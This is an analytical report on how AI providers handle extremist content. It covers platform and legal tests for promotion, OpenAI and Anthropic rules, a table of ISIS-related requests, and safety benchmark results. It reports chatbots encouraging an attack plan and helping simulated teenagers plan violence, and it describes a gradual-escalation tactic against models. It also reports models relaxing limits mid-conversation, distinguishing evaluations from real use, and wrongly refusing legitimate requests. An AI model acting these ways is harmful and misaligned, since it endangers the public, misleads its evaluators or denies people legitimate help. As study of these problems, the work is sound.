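Risius and colleagues designed their matrix mainly for groups and movements, so the level they would assign here is uncertain. The call for attacks is a sign of terrorism, but a single essay reveals little about organisation, such as whether people are dividing up the work of planning violence. A platform would have to decide how much the missing signs of organisation should count.

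All three proposals become less reliable when the admired attacker is a school shooter with no political aim. The tiers proposed by Byman and Meserole cover "terrorist or extremist" violence, and Byman and Meserole acknowledge that calls for ordinary criminal violence can sound similar. Davey and colleagues looked for an intent to inspire violent extremism, and the Dynamic Matrix measures ideological engagement. A provider could close this gap by prohibiting the promotion of mass violence for any reason.

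In November 2025, ISD compared the rules of ten services and found that only X, Roblox and SoundCloud clearly covered mass violence. Instagram's rules covered it in part, by banning content that glorifies attacks with multiple victims. Tumblr, the main platform for the TCC, covered it only when the violence targeted a protected group. ISD still judged the platforms' rules fairly comprehensive overall, because other policies apply to much of this material. It considered weak enforcement the larger problem.

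### Lawful politics, dark fiction and angry teenagers

Criteria based on behaviour can cover a lot of legitimate speech. When GIFCT interviewed its members in 2021, they pointed out that information about explosives is normal in forums on hunting or fireworks, and that self-defence forums discuss how to injure people. They worried that a rule written for terrorists would eventually be applied to other users.

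Radical politics is at particular risk of being labelled extremist under the Dynamic Matrix, which treats extremism as a departure from what is normal in a place. The Matrix uses the plural "extremisms" partly to avoid stigmatising minorities with unusual views, such as radical veganism. But a lawful revolutionary party could easily show several fringe cues, such as blaming outsiders for its country's problems or refusing to tolerate dissent among its members.

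A severity threshold answers most of this objection. If a provider refused only content in Byman and Meserole's top two tiers, its model could still write an essay arguing for revolution or the break-up of a country, as long as the essay did not promote violence. It could also write one in favour of an ethnically pure state, which many people would find repugnant. The threshold would also allow most of the memes and images that Davey and colleagues found on Terrorgram. Allowing this material seems acceptable, since a model that refused to put a slogan on a picture of a Greek statue would mostly frustrate people with no interest in fascism.

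Requiring a link to violence works less well for fiction, because novels contain violent speeches. *The Turner Diaries*, a 1978 novel about a race war, has inspired several attacks, and Davey and colleagues classed it as violent material. TCC members also write fan fiction about killers. But a thriller writer may need a convincing speech for a villain. A provider can ask whether the text urges readers to commit violence or only shows a character doing so, but a user could ask for a story and then copy the speech out of it.

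It is often unclear whether a teenager poses any threat. Landress (2026), in *Between Meme Culture and Warning Behaviour*, describes moderators and school staff having to interpret violent-looking posts that may name no group, seldom state an intention and rarely express a coherent ideology. Some of the young people who post them are dangerous, while others are joking or want attention. Many participants in networks like 764 are also victims and may have harmed others under coercion.

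Human review can help with such cases, but it is slow and reviewers often disagree, as the annotators did in Riabi and colleagues' study. Byman and Meserole recommended an appeals process and regular independent audits for GIFCT's database, and a provider could use both to find its reviewers' mistakes.

The consequences of a mistake also depend on what the provider does. A 14-year-old loses very little if a model wrongly declines to write him a violent speech but keeps talking to him, whereas the harm could be serious if the provider labels him a terrorist. ISD recommends connecting young people in these communities with support services and advises against messages designed to talk them out of an ideology. That advice suits a chatbot, which can ask an angry user what has happened without first working out what he believes.

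### Why behaviour criteria suit models

Most new text from a chatbot has no extremist group behind it, even when the user wants propaganda. A criterion based on who produced the content is therefore hard to apply, but one based on behaviour needs only the request, the output and the surrounding conversation, which the provider usually has. The same rule can apply whether the user mentions ISIS, an invented militia or no group at all, and it does not need updating when a group within 764 changes its name.

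When no organisation is behind the violence, the provider has to make more judgements. Checking whether a name is on a list gives a definite answer, but careful people differ on whether an essay glorifies an attack, how severe it is and whether it addresses real readers. ISD warns that keyword filters struggle with these communities because much of the meaning is in images, style and shared references.

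Davey and colleagues suggested that platforms can sometimes resolve doubt about a post by looking at the community around it. A chatbot provider's best substitute is the user's earlier requests. If a user asks for an essay on a past attacker, these show whether the user had spent the previous weeks doing schoolwork or asking how to become as famous as the attacker.

A rule against promoting violence also cannot cover everything that a network like 764 does. A member might ask a model for friendly messages to win the trust of a lonely 12-year-old. The messages would contain nothing extremist, so the provider would have to catch them under its child safety rules. ISD recommends that companies coordinate the teams responsible for child safety, cybercrime and violence, because these networks' activities fall under all three.

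Even for violence, providers have to decide how much praise to allow. If the invented essay admired the attacker but did not call for more attacks, Byman and Meserole would still put it in tier two, because that tier includes glorifying past violence. GIFCT's behavioural criteria would not cover it, even if a hate group had published it under its own logo, because they require the content itself to advocate violence. Much of what TCC members post also admires attackers without calling for more attacks. A serious biography of the same attacker would contain many of the same facts as the essay.

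## Telling discussion from promotion

Most companies' rules prohibit an essay that admires an attacker, because it promotes the attack, but usually allow a serious biography of him. Promotion means praising or justifying violence, recruiting for it or urging people to support it, rather than describing or analysing it. Platforms and legislators have written several tests for promotion, but these were meant for people who publish their own words, whereas a chatbot's answer has no obvious speaker and, at first, only one reader.

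### Meta's rules on glorification

Meta forbids users to glorify, support or represent the organisations and people on its list. Representing a group means claiming to belong to it or running a page in its name, which moderators can usually spot. Glorification is harder to spot. Meta defines it as arguing that a group's violence was acceptable (its example is "Hitler did nothing wrong"), celebrating the violence as an achievement, or wishing to join the group or be the attacker. The same rules cover attacks that Meta has designated, so the admiring essay could break the rules even if the attacker belonged to no group.

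Users may still report on listed groups, discuss them neutrally, condemn them or satirise them. Meta's examples allow a user to write that al-Qaeda is less of a threat than ISIS because it lacks leadership and money, but not that Hizbul Mujahideen, a militant group in Kashmir, is winning the war for a free and independent Kashmir. Both sentences assess how well an armed group is doing, and an analyst could believe either of them. The Kashmir sentence apparently counts as glorification because it describes the war's aim approvingly. Yet Meta also says that its rules allow peaceful advocacy of political outcomes, presumably including Kashmiri independence.

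Until 2023, Meta banned all "praise" of listed groups, a stricter rule than the ban on glorification that replaced it. The Intercept (2023) reported that when Meta made the change, it acknowledged internally that the old policy had censored more speech than intended. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) Policy Update* lists peace agreements, elections and human rights among the subjects Meta wanted users to be able to discuss. Under the old rule, Meta could remove a post that welcomed a rebel group's decision to sign a ceasefire. Part of that rule survives in how Meta treats unclear references to Tier 1 groups, which can include positive remarks that do not glorify violence.

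### The dispute over "shaheed"

The harm from removing doubtful posts is clearest with the Arabic word "shaheed". It roughly means "martyr", but speakers of Arabic and several other languages also use it for people who die in accidents, in wars or as victims of terrorism. Meta treated the word as praise whenever it referred to somebody on the list. According to Jewish Insider's *Meta to end ban of word ‘shaheed’ after year-long review* (2024), the word led to more removals on Meta's platforms than any other word or phrase.

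In February 2023, Meta asked the Oversight Board, an independent body that it funds, to choose between three possible policies. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, the Board delayed its opinion to check its recommendations against how people were using the word during the war. Its opinion, published in March 2024, called Meta's approach overbroad. Meta had failed to consider the word's other meanings, and its rule could catch news reports about violence. Under the rule, Meta often removed posts by Arabic speakers without serving the policy's purpose.

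The Board recommended that Meta remove a post containing "shaheed" only if the post broke another rule or carried a signal of violence. The signals were a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry one (or a call for others to do so), and a reference to an attack that Meta has designated. Meta tested this on real posts, and according to its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, initial results indicated that the narrower rule still caught the most potentially harmful content without a disproportionate effect on speech. In July 2024, the company said it would end the blanket ban.

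SMEX (2024), a digital rights group in Beirut, welcomed the opinion. CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, warned in *Shaheed* (2024) that the looser rule could promote pro-terror content and urged Meta to put more resources into enforcement. The results of Meta's test favour the Board's position, although Meta ran and judged the test itself.

A chatbot that treated "shaheed" as praise would repeat Meta's mistake, for example by refusing to help a family write a death notice for a cousin killed in an air strike. The Board's signals would only partly help a model provider. A stated wish to take up arms is as informative in a chat as in a post, but a text answer contains no picture of a weapon, and almost any history of an attack refers to a designated attack, so such a reference is weak evidence of promotion.

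### Evidence lost along with propaganda

Enforcing rules against promotion can also destroy evidence, because investigators need the footage that perpetrators film to boast about their crimes. In August 2017, the International Criminal Court relied heavily on execution videos from social media when it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander. That month, groups documenting the war in Syria reported that YouTube had removed their videos and channels after it began using machine learning to find extremist material.

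In *“Video Unavailable”*, Human Rights Watch (2020) checked 5,396 pieces of social media content cited in its reports and found that 619, or 11 percent, were gone. Some may have disappeared for reasons other than terrorism rules, but professional researchers had considered all of them worth citing. The count also excludes anything that disappeared before a researcher saw it.

A model provider is less likely to do this kind of damage, because a chatbot's refusal to transcribe an execution video doesn't delete the video. But the investigator loses a useful tool, especially if there are hundreds of hours of footage in several languages, and loses much more if the provider bans the account.

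### What the law asks

Article 2(7) of the European Union's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online defines such content mostly by what it does. It covers material that asks people to commit terrorist offences or take part in a terrorist group's activities, gives instructions for making or using weapons for terrorism, or threatens an attack. It also covers incitement, including indirect incitement through glorifying terrorist acts, but only where the material creates a danger that someone may commit an offence.

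Article 1(3) exempts material that people disseminate to the public for education, journalism, art, research, or preventing or countering terrorism. This includes polemical and controversial views in public debate. Whoever applies the exemption has to assess the true purpose, so labelling a recruitment leaflet "for educational use only" does not exempt it.

In Britain, section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to publish a statement that a reasonable person would be likely to understand as directly or indirectly encouraging terrorism. The publisher must intend to encourage members of the public or be reckless about doing so. Glorification counts as encouragement if readers could infer that they should copy the glorified conduct in present circumstances, so the offence usually doesn't cover praise for a rebel from the distant past. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone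 was encouraged. A publisher who was only reckless has a defence if the statement clearly neither expressed the publisher's views nor had the publisher's endorsement.

American law protects far more speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of possible "revengeance" at a filmed rally. The Court held that the government may punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. An essay calling for attacks at some unspecified time is therefore usually legal, unless the writer is working with a listed group.

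These tests rely on different combinations of intent, context, audience and likely effect.

| Test | Intent | Context | Audience | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's policy | The user has to make it clear | Caption, news reporting, satire | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition |
| EU regulation, on incitement | The true purpose of dissemination | Wording and circumstances | The public | A danger that somebody may commit an offence |
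| UK section 1 | Intention or recklessness | The whole statement and the manner of publication | Members of the public | How a reasonable person would understand it |
| US incitement | The speaker aims to produce lawless action | The situation at the time | People who might act at once | Imminent lawless action is likely |

### Applying the tests to a model's answer

It is doubtful that a model has intentions, and courts have no established way to attribute any to it. In January 2024, Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, wrote in The Daily Telegraph that a chatbot on Character.AI had posed as an ISIS leader and tried to recruit him. He pointed out that only humans can commit terrorism offences and that it was hard to identify a person legally responsible for what the chatbot wrote.

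The user has intentions, but the provider sees only some of the evidence for them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, intent or plans for the answer. A terrorist recruiter can claim to be a novelist, but a user who has spent an hour on plot and characters before asking for a villain's speech is probably writing a novel.

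A user can share a model's answer with a wider audience. A private answer is probably not yet a publication to members of the public under the British law, but posting it on Telegram would be. An answer can also do real harm when only one person reads it. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a companion chatbot on the Replika app about his plan, and it had encouraged him.

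Likely effect is the hardest of these factors to judge. A court applying *Brandenburg* can ask who was in the crowd and what happened next, but a provider has to decide before anything has happened. The provider can look for features that would make the text useful to a recruiter, such as addressing the reader directly, naming a real group, explaining how to contact it or calling for action on a particular day. These features help the provider judge how the text would work if someone copied it, even when the provider knows nothing about the person asking.

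### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, forbids content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence". Developers and users can't switch this rule off. Models may still discuss such agendas factually or critically in contexts like news, history and education.

In the document's examples, a model should explain what ISIS is but should not write a pamphlet persuading young people to join, even with a disclaimer. It can explain how such pamphlets work and how communities counter them. If a user asks for an example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", the model should quote a line, identify it as propaganda and explain the harm. Presenting the same line as a common slogan of its time would break the rule. Meta expects users who quote a listed group to add a caption,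 but here the model has to add the explanation itself.

Meta removes a post about a listed group if the user's intent is unclear, whereas OpenAI tells its models to assume the best about an ambiguous request and never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI's approach seems right for a chatbot. A user who asks a short question has not published anything, and asking about motives mostly inconveniences honest users, because dishonest ones can lie. But if a user reveals a plan to do something illicit, the model should refuse to help, even with information it would normally give.

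OpenAI also allows its models to translate, paraphrase, summarise or classify text that a user supplies, or correct its grammar, even if they would not be allowed to write that text themselves. Only sexual content involving minors is completely excluded, so this exception appears to cover extremist propaganda. The user has to provide the text itself, not just a title or a link, and the model may not add new prohibited material or fill in missing parts. OpenAI reasons that people who already have a text gain little from a transformed copy, that ordinary software can do much of this work, and that content moderators need these transformations.

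This reasoning is weaker for propaganda than for most restricted material. Someone who pastes in an Arabic leaflet already has it, but translating it into German could make it available to new readers. Correcting the grammar of a recruiter's draft could also make it more persuasive. OpenAI leaves some of these cases to safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring for unusual activity, because the model often lacks the context to judge them.

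The rules for fiction are less clear. By default, OpenAI wants models to help with creative writing and role-play without imposing an objective viewpoint, but its rule on extremism has higher authority. That rule does not mention artistic contexts, which the EU regulation explicitly exempts. Under a literal reading of the rule, a villain's speech praising an attack counts as content that praises an extremist agenda. OpenAI probably does not intend to ban such speeches, since its separate rule on gore allows for artistic contexts, but the document does not state this.

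OpenAI updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rules on extremism or supplied text, but both updates included small edits that the notes do not describe.

### Anthropic's change of wording

Anthropic has reworded its rule in a way that matters for fiction and history. Its policy effective 6 June 2024 prohibited using its products to "depict support for" organisations or individuals associated with violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour. By November 2026, Anthropic had replaced this phrase with "provide material support for".

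Depicting support could mean almost any portrayal of it. Read literally, the old rule covered a villain's speech, a play about a radicalised teenager and perhaps a historian's reconstruction of an ISIS rally. Providing material support means doing something for a group, which a novelist who invents a speech does not normally do.

Anthropic made similar changes elsewhere in the policy. In 2024, it barred content depicting sexual violence or animal cruelty, and violent or gory content inspired by real acts of violence. It now bars users from promoting, trivialising or glorifying graphic violence, sexual violence or animal cruelty. A graphic novel about a real massacre could break the 2024 rule because of its subject, but it would break the newer one only if it treated the massacre in one of those ways. These changes suggest that Anthropic was shifting its rules from what a text shows to what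 the user does with it.

Both versions ban inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism, so recruitment material remains unacceptable. The change matters most for texts that express support without clearly promoting violence, such as an essay defending a listed group's social programmes. Under either version, it is debatable whether that essay counts as promotion.

The new phrase is also ambiguous. In American criminal law it has a broad meaning that includes services. If Anthropic reads it that broadly, a user who translated a harmless announcement for a listed group would break the rule, but one who translated it for a newspaper would not. The rewording does not show that Claude now answers differently, because the policy governs what users may do and Anthropic trains the model separately.

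### Eight requests about ISIS

Suppose users send a chatbot eight requests about the ideology of ISIS. The likely rulings below are based on OpenAI's rules where those are clear enough to apply, and otherwise on judgements about what a careful provider would do.

| Request | Nearest case on a platform | Likely ruling | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain its appeal to young people | Neutral discussion | Answer | A good explanation repeats the promises that attract recruits |
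| Summarise an attacker's manifesto | News report | Answer, and attribute the claims to the attacker | The summary may be easier to read than the original |
| Translate a leaflet that the user pastes in | Reposting a statement without a caption | Translate | The leaflet can reach new readers |
| Write a villain's speech for a novel | Fiction or satire | Write it as part of a scene | The user can copy the speech and leave out the scene |
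| Argue its case in a classroom debate | Political advocacy | Argue for religious government, but not for violence | ISIS's aims are hard to separate from its methods |
| Speak as a recruiter | Claiming to be a member | Usually refuse, and offer to explain the techniques | People who train youth workers have a use for it |
| Draft a message to dissuade recruits | Condemnation | Write it | It may target the politics of one group |
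| Make 200 recruitment posts to train a classifier | A researcher sharing propaganda | Refuse, and offer to label real posts | Developers need examples, but so do recruiters |

Whether a model may describe how recruits typically become radicalised and travel to conflict zones can depend on who asks. A teacher could receive this description. But in one of OpenAI's examples, a user is thinking about joining ISIS because it claims to defend traditions, and giving them the same description would break the rules. OpenAI wants the model to discourage this user without lecturing, and to point them to people who can help.

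The manifesto is a simpler case. If the user pastes it in, summarizing it is a permitted transformation. If the user gives only the attacker's name, the model can describe the manifesto's argument as a matter of historical fact, but it should not find and reproduce the text.

The closest precedent for the debate is OpenAI's example of a user who asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The model should write one, citing achievements such as industrialisation and mentioning the millions of deaths for which his regime was responsible. A provider might reasonably be stricter about ISIS, because ISIS still recruits, while an essay praising Stalin's industrialisation is unlikely to lead anyone to join an organisation. British law draws a similar line based on whether readers would infer that they should copy the conduct today. The model could still argue that religious law should govern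 a state, because many people who hold that view reject violence.

Even a request for messages against ISIS may conflict with another of OpenAI's rules, which bars models from writing content designed to manipulate the political views of a specific person or demographic group. Prevention workers usually want a targeted message, for example for Somali teenagers in one city who have been watching recruitment videos. OpenAI recommends that a model offer ideas for counter-messaging when it refuses to write an ISIS pamphlet, so the company does not object to the purpose. But a model that applied the targeting rule strictly could refuse to write the message or make it too general to be useful.

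The request for training data shows a gap between the law and provider rules. The EU regulation exempts material that people disseminate for research, but OpenAI does not let a model create new prohibited material, even for a good cause. The model may label 200 posts that the researcher supplies, but it may not write 200 more. This is inconvenient for developers of classifiers, who already struggle to find enough examples of terrorist content. The restriction is understandable, though, because without it anyone could obtain a large batch of finished propaganda by falsely claiming to be a researcher.

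### Writing in an extremist's voice

The hardest requests in the table ask the model to be persuasive on behalf of an extremist. Novelists need this because readers cannot understand why an intelligent character follows a recruiter who speaks in clichés, and they may conclude that only fools are at risk. A history teacher might want a speech that sounds convincing at first so that students can work out how it manipulates them.

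There is some evidence that this kind of exercise helps. Saleh, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), in *Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques*, tested an online game in which people play a recruiter. Players became better than a control group at judging how manipulative a message was. The experiment measured what people recognised shortly after playing, so it doesn't show that they would resist a real recruiter months later. But it suggests that seeing recruitment from the recruiter's side can be useful to people who have no sympathy for the cause.

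The objection is that a villain's speech loses its fictional context when somebody copies it out of the story, and a disclaimer offers no better protection. OpenAI's example of an unacceptable answer is an ISIS pamphlet that opens with a disclaimer that the model does not endorse these views, which a recruiter could delete in a few seconds.

Recruiters already have plenty of genuine propaganda, so one more speech can do less harm. Genuine ISIS texts carry an authority that a chatbot's imitation lacks. But a model can adapt a speech to a particular town, grievance or dialect, and platforms cannot detect the result by matching it to earlier copies. Polished text that fits a real audience is therefore a greater risk than a competent monologue for a fictional villain.

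A provider can judge a recruitment speech in a novel by asking whether it would work as propaganda if somebody copied it out of the book. A monologue for an invented movement, with interruptions from other characters and references to the plot, would be of little use to ISIS. A speech that names ISIS, addresses young men in Birmingham and tells them whom to contact would still work as propaganda. The model can write the first kind in full. For the second, it can keep the anger and the false promises but direct them at a character, and leave out the contact details.

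This approach works less well for some writers than for others. A novelist writing about life in Raqqa under ISIS cannot replace ISIS with an invented movement without damaging the book. The model could still write a sermon that refers to the city and the people listening, since those details also tie it to the scene. Teachers often have an easier alternative because they can paste in a real speech for the model to annotate.

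Role-play is riskier than a written speech because the model adapts to the user. A model playing a recruiter can find out what a lonely user wants and offer it, without writing anything that would work as propaganda on its own. A youth worker practising a difficult conversation needs some of that responsiveness, but the provider cannot easily tell the youth worker from the lonely user. In December 2025, OpenAI added a rule that ChatGPT should refuse violent immersive role-play with users aged 13 to 17. For adults, a model could agree to a short exercise with a stated purpose, stop regularly to discuss the techniques, and drop the character if the user began to sound persuaded.

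Providers could also give vetted professionals more freedom. Anthropic lets some users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for access with adjusted safeguards, but its policy lists no such programme for people who study or prevent extremism. A university or an established charity could probably pass the checks. An unpublished novelist could not easily prove a legitimate purpose and would still depend on the model's assessment of the request.

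## How models perform on tests of extremist requests

Before releasing a model, providers test how often it breaks their rules. In 2020, Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, researchers at the Middlebury Institute, found that OpenAI's GPT-3 could write plausible text for several extremist ideologies with little prompting. OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 to refuse such requests. Today's chatbots usually refuse plain requests for propaganda, so testers concentrate on harder cases. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish results for extremism as a separate category.

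### OpenAI's difficult conversations

OpenAI's main test, the Production Benchmarks, uses conversations modelled on challenging examples from real use. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the failure rates are far higher than in ordinary use. The score is the share of answers that do not break OpenAI's policy. OpenAI tests the model by itself, without outside safeguards such as classifiers.

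OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August with an update to ChatGPT, gives extremism scores for six models. The third column below is inferred from the scores.

| Model | Score on text | Implied failures out of 53 | Score on images with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.943 | 3 | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.925 | 4 | 0.969 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | 0.943 | 3 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | 0.943 | 3 | 0.982 |
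| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.906 | 5 | 0.950 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 0.925 | 4 | 0.930 |

OpenAI does not give the number of conversations, but the text scores suggest there were 53. The scores equal 48/53, 49/53 and 50/53, rounded to three decimals. If each conversation counts equally, no smaller number fits, because one conversation would change the score by more than the gap between neighbouring scores. A multiple of 53, such as 106, would also fit. If the number is 53, GPT-5.6 Sol failed five conversations and the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant failed three.

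A difference of two conversations could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 53 conversations is compatible with a true success rate of about 80 to 96 percent on conversations of this kind. For the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the range is about 85 to 98 percent. OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference on extremism between either new model and the June version.

That is weak reassurance, because such a small test can only detect large changes. In May, OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which counts only the conversations that one model passes and the other fails. Suppose a new model fails *n* conversations that the old one passed, and the old one fails none that the new one passed. If the models were equally safe, a result this lopsided would have probability 2 × (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 6.3 percent for five conversations and 3.1 percent for six. By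 the usual 5 percent standard, the new model would therefore have to fail at least six more conversations than the old one, a drop of about 11 points, for the difference to be statistically significant.

Scores can also change between reports. GPT-5.3 Instant had a perfect score on extremism in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, but scored 0.943 in the August table. That drop is larger than the difference between any two models in that table. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores from different system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), because its policies, graders and datasets change.

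The image results may be more informative. Each example in this test pairs a picture with a written request that breaks the rules. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 7.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI calls this a minor regression with low statistical significance. But the gaps between the image scores are so small that the test must have at least about 170 examples, which probably makes it at least three times as large as the text test.

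For newer models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a "safe completion rate", which also covers actions a model takes. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra performed as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on extremism, but not significantly. GPT-5.5 Instant at launch and GPT-5.6 Sol had also scored slightly below the models they replaced. Each small drop is weak evidence on its own, but three in successive releases are a good reason to use a larger test.

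OpenAI has since released more models and published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an October update, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The August scores are therefore for an older generation of models.

Models have improved much more clearly at resisting deliberate attacks. On prompts designed to get round safeguards against violent requests, GPT-6 Astra refused 94.7 percent of the moderate ones and 98.3 percent of the severe ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 21.6 and 48.3 percent. However, the prompts had been written to defeat earlier models.

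### Anthropic's simulated users

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model under two names. In these tests, "Mythos 5.1" means the model without a system prompt (standing instructions that a provider places before a conversation). "Fable 5.1" means the model on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. The distinction matters because developers who build products on Claude through Anthropic's programming interface (API) may write their own system prompt or use none.

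Anthropic first tests single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model gave no harmful help in response to 94.67 percent of harmful requests, which means it failed on about one in 19. On claude.ai, which uses a system prompt, the figure was 99.53 percent, or about one failure in 213.

These figures combine all 16 areas. Anthropic gives separate single-request results for child safety, self-harm and eating disorders, but not for violent extremism. It says that, without a system prompt, the model scored lower than Claude Opus 5 mostly because of requests about illegal drugs and, to a lesser extent, targeted violence. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly, and it counted many answers as failures because they included procedural detail, even though they discouraged drug use.

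Anthropic separately tests how its models handle violent extremism in longer conversations. Its policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user and tries to steer the conversation towards harm. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 did worse on violent extremism than its predecessor, Mythos 5. The claude.ai system prompt improved results in every area tested.

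The system prompt can make a large difference. In conversations about self-harm, the share the model handled appropriately rose from 60 percent without the prompt to 94 percent with it. The 60 percent figure had a margin of error of plus or minus 14 points, so some of Anthropic's conversation tests are also small. Each area has its own grading rules, so these percentages do not measure how well the model handled extremists.

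The experts who read the transcripts found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. An extremist recruiter could exploit this by asking for an analysis of a speech, then a summary of its best arguments, and then a version for local teenagers.

OpenAI has a related test for violence, in which the user's intent is clear only from the whole conversation. GPT-6 Astra improved significantly on it. OpenAI also ran the test with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. But OpenAI's simulations of long conversations that adapt to the model's answers cover only mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A version for extremism could show whether a chatbot gradually starts agreeing with a user's grievances.

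OpenAI's tests for users under 18 have a similar gap. Their six categories include gore and dangerous challenges, but not extremism, even though some recent attackers were 13.

### Writing in a persona's voice

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, reports that the model did well on questions about radicalisation, material support and attempts to legitimise violence. But on a small number of prompts, it was more willing than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, to write persuasive content in the voice of a persona the user had requested. Anthropic would have preferred it to explain the topic analytically, and mitigated the problem on claude.ai.

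Anthropic found a similar problem in Mythos 5.1, which was slightly more likely than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist if the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic describes this problem as slight and not pervasive. It had also noted that Opus 5 was susceptible to fictional and role-play framings, so three releases in a few months had related problems.

It is hard to judge how serious these findings are because Anthropic does not publish the prompts or answers. Outsiders cannot tell whether Sonnet 5 wrote a monologue for a fictional character or something a recruiter could post. A few examples, with the most usable passages removed, would help more than a more precise overall score.

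The claude.ai results also do not show what happens in other products. If a developer builds a role-play app on Sonnet 5 with a short system prompt about staying in character, the app will lack the instructions that mitigated the problem on claude.ai, and its own instructions may make the problem worse. The developer would need to test the finished app.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use, although the effect on its behaviour so far seemed modest.

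### Refusing legitimate requests

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on OpenAI's extremism test, but it would be useless to students, moderators and people trying to get a relative out of an extremist group. Providers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests that resemble prohibited ones.

Anthropic uses sensitive but acceptable requests in the same 16 areas and seven languages as its harmful ones.

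| Model | Over-refusal without system prompt | Over-refusal on claude.ai | Harmless answers without system prompt | Harmless answers on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |

For each model, the system prompt made answers to harmful requests safer but also increased refusals of benign ones. The increase looks small. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused about one benign request in 300. Without a system prompt it refused none, so it must have accepted any benign requests about extremism in the set.

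A low average rate of wrong refusals can still hide a high rate in one area. If the 16 areas are equally large, Fable 5.1's rate for extremism on claude.ai is at most about 5.4 percent, which it would reach only if all its wrong refusals there concerned extremism. Sonnet 5's increase in wrong refusals was concentrated in questions about explosives, including safety procedures and regulation. On claude.ai, Sonnet 5 was also more cautious about legitimate child safety requests, such as those about content moderation. Moderators of terrorist content could encounter the same caution.

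OpenAI compares safety on harmful requests with helpfulness on legitimate ones and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both. It cautions that GPT-6 Luna's high scores for resisting attacks may partly come from a broader tendency to refuse.

Academic tests have also tended to treat over-refusal as a general problem. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, including questions about historical events such as assassinations. A test for extremism could pair a request to explain why an ISIS video appealed to recruits with a request to write its sequel, or a request for a memorial notice for a "shaheed" killed in an air strike with a request for a poster glorifying a suicide bomber. To pass, a model would need to answer the first request in each pair and decline the second. Testers could see whether it had learned to tell the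 requests apart or was only reacting to the vocabulary.

### Tests by outsiders

Outside testers can compare companies' models on the same requests, which is not possible using the companies' own reports. The 2025 model cards for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 combined many kinds of harmful request and gave no separate rate for extremism.

In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, published an index that scored six leading models on more than 25,000 chats. The tests covered anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist content, and used survey questions, longer conversations, documents and images. Anthropic's Claude had the highest overall score, 80 out of 100, and xAI's Grok had the lowest, 21. Claude scored lower on extremist content, at 62.

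Unlike OpenAI's scores, the ADL's measure whether models recognise harmful ideas and argue against them, so a model could lose points for a neutral summary that OpenAI's policy would allow. The ADL's categories also reflect its own views, and many people dispute where criticism of Zionism becomes hateful. Claude's score of 62 therefore does not mean that it promoted extremism in 38 percent of the chats.

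CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested whether ten chatbots would help users plan attacks, and published the results in March 2026. Researchers posed as teenage boys planning violence, including school shootings and attacks on synagogues. Eight of the chatbots helped in most cases, for instance with locations or weapons. The other two, Claude and Snapchat's My AI, usually refused. The test is a better guide to how chatbots handle requests about dangerous activity than to whether they write extremist text.

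These tests differ in what counts as a success.

| Test | Who supplies the requests | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Production Benchmarks | Conversations based on real use | The answer does not break OpenAI's policy |
| Anthropic's single requests | Prompts in 16 policy areas | The answer does not help with the harm |
| Anthropic's conversations | A Claude model playing a user | The model behaves appropriately throughout |
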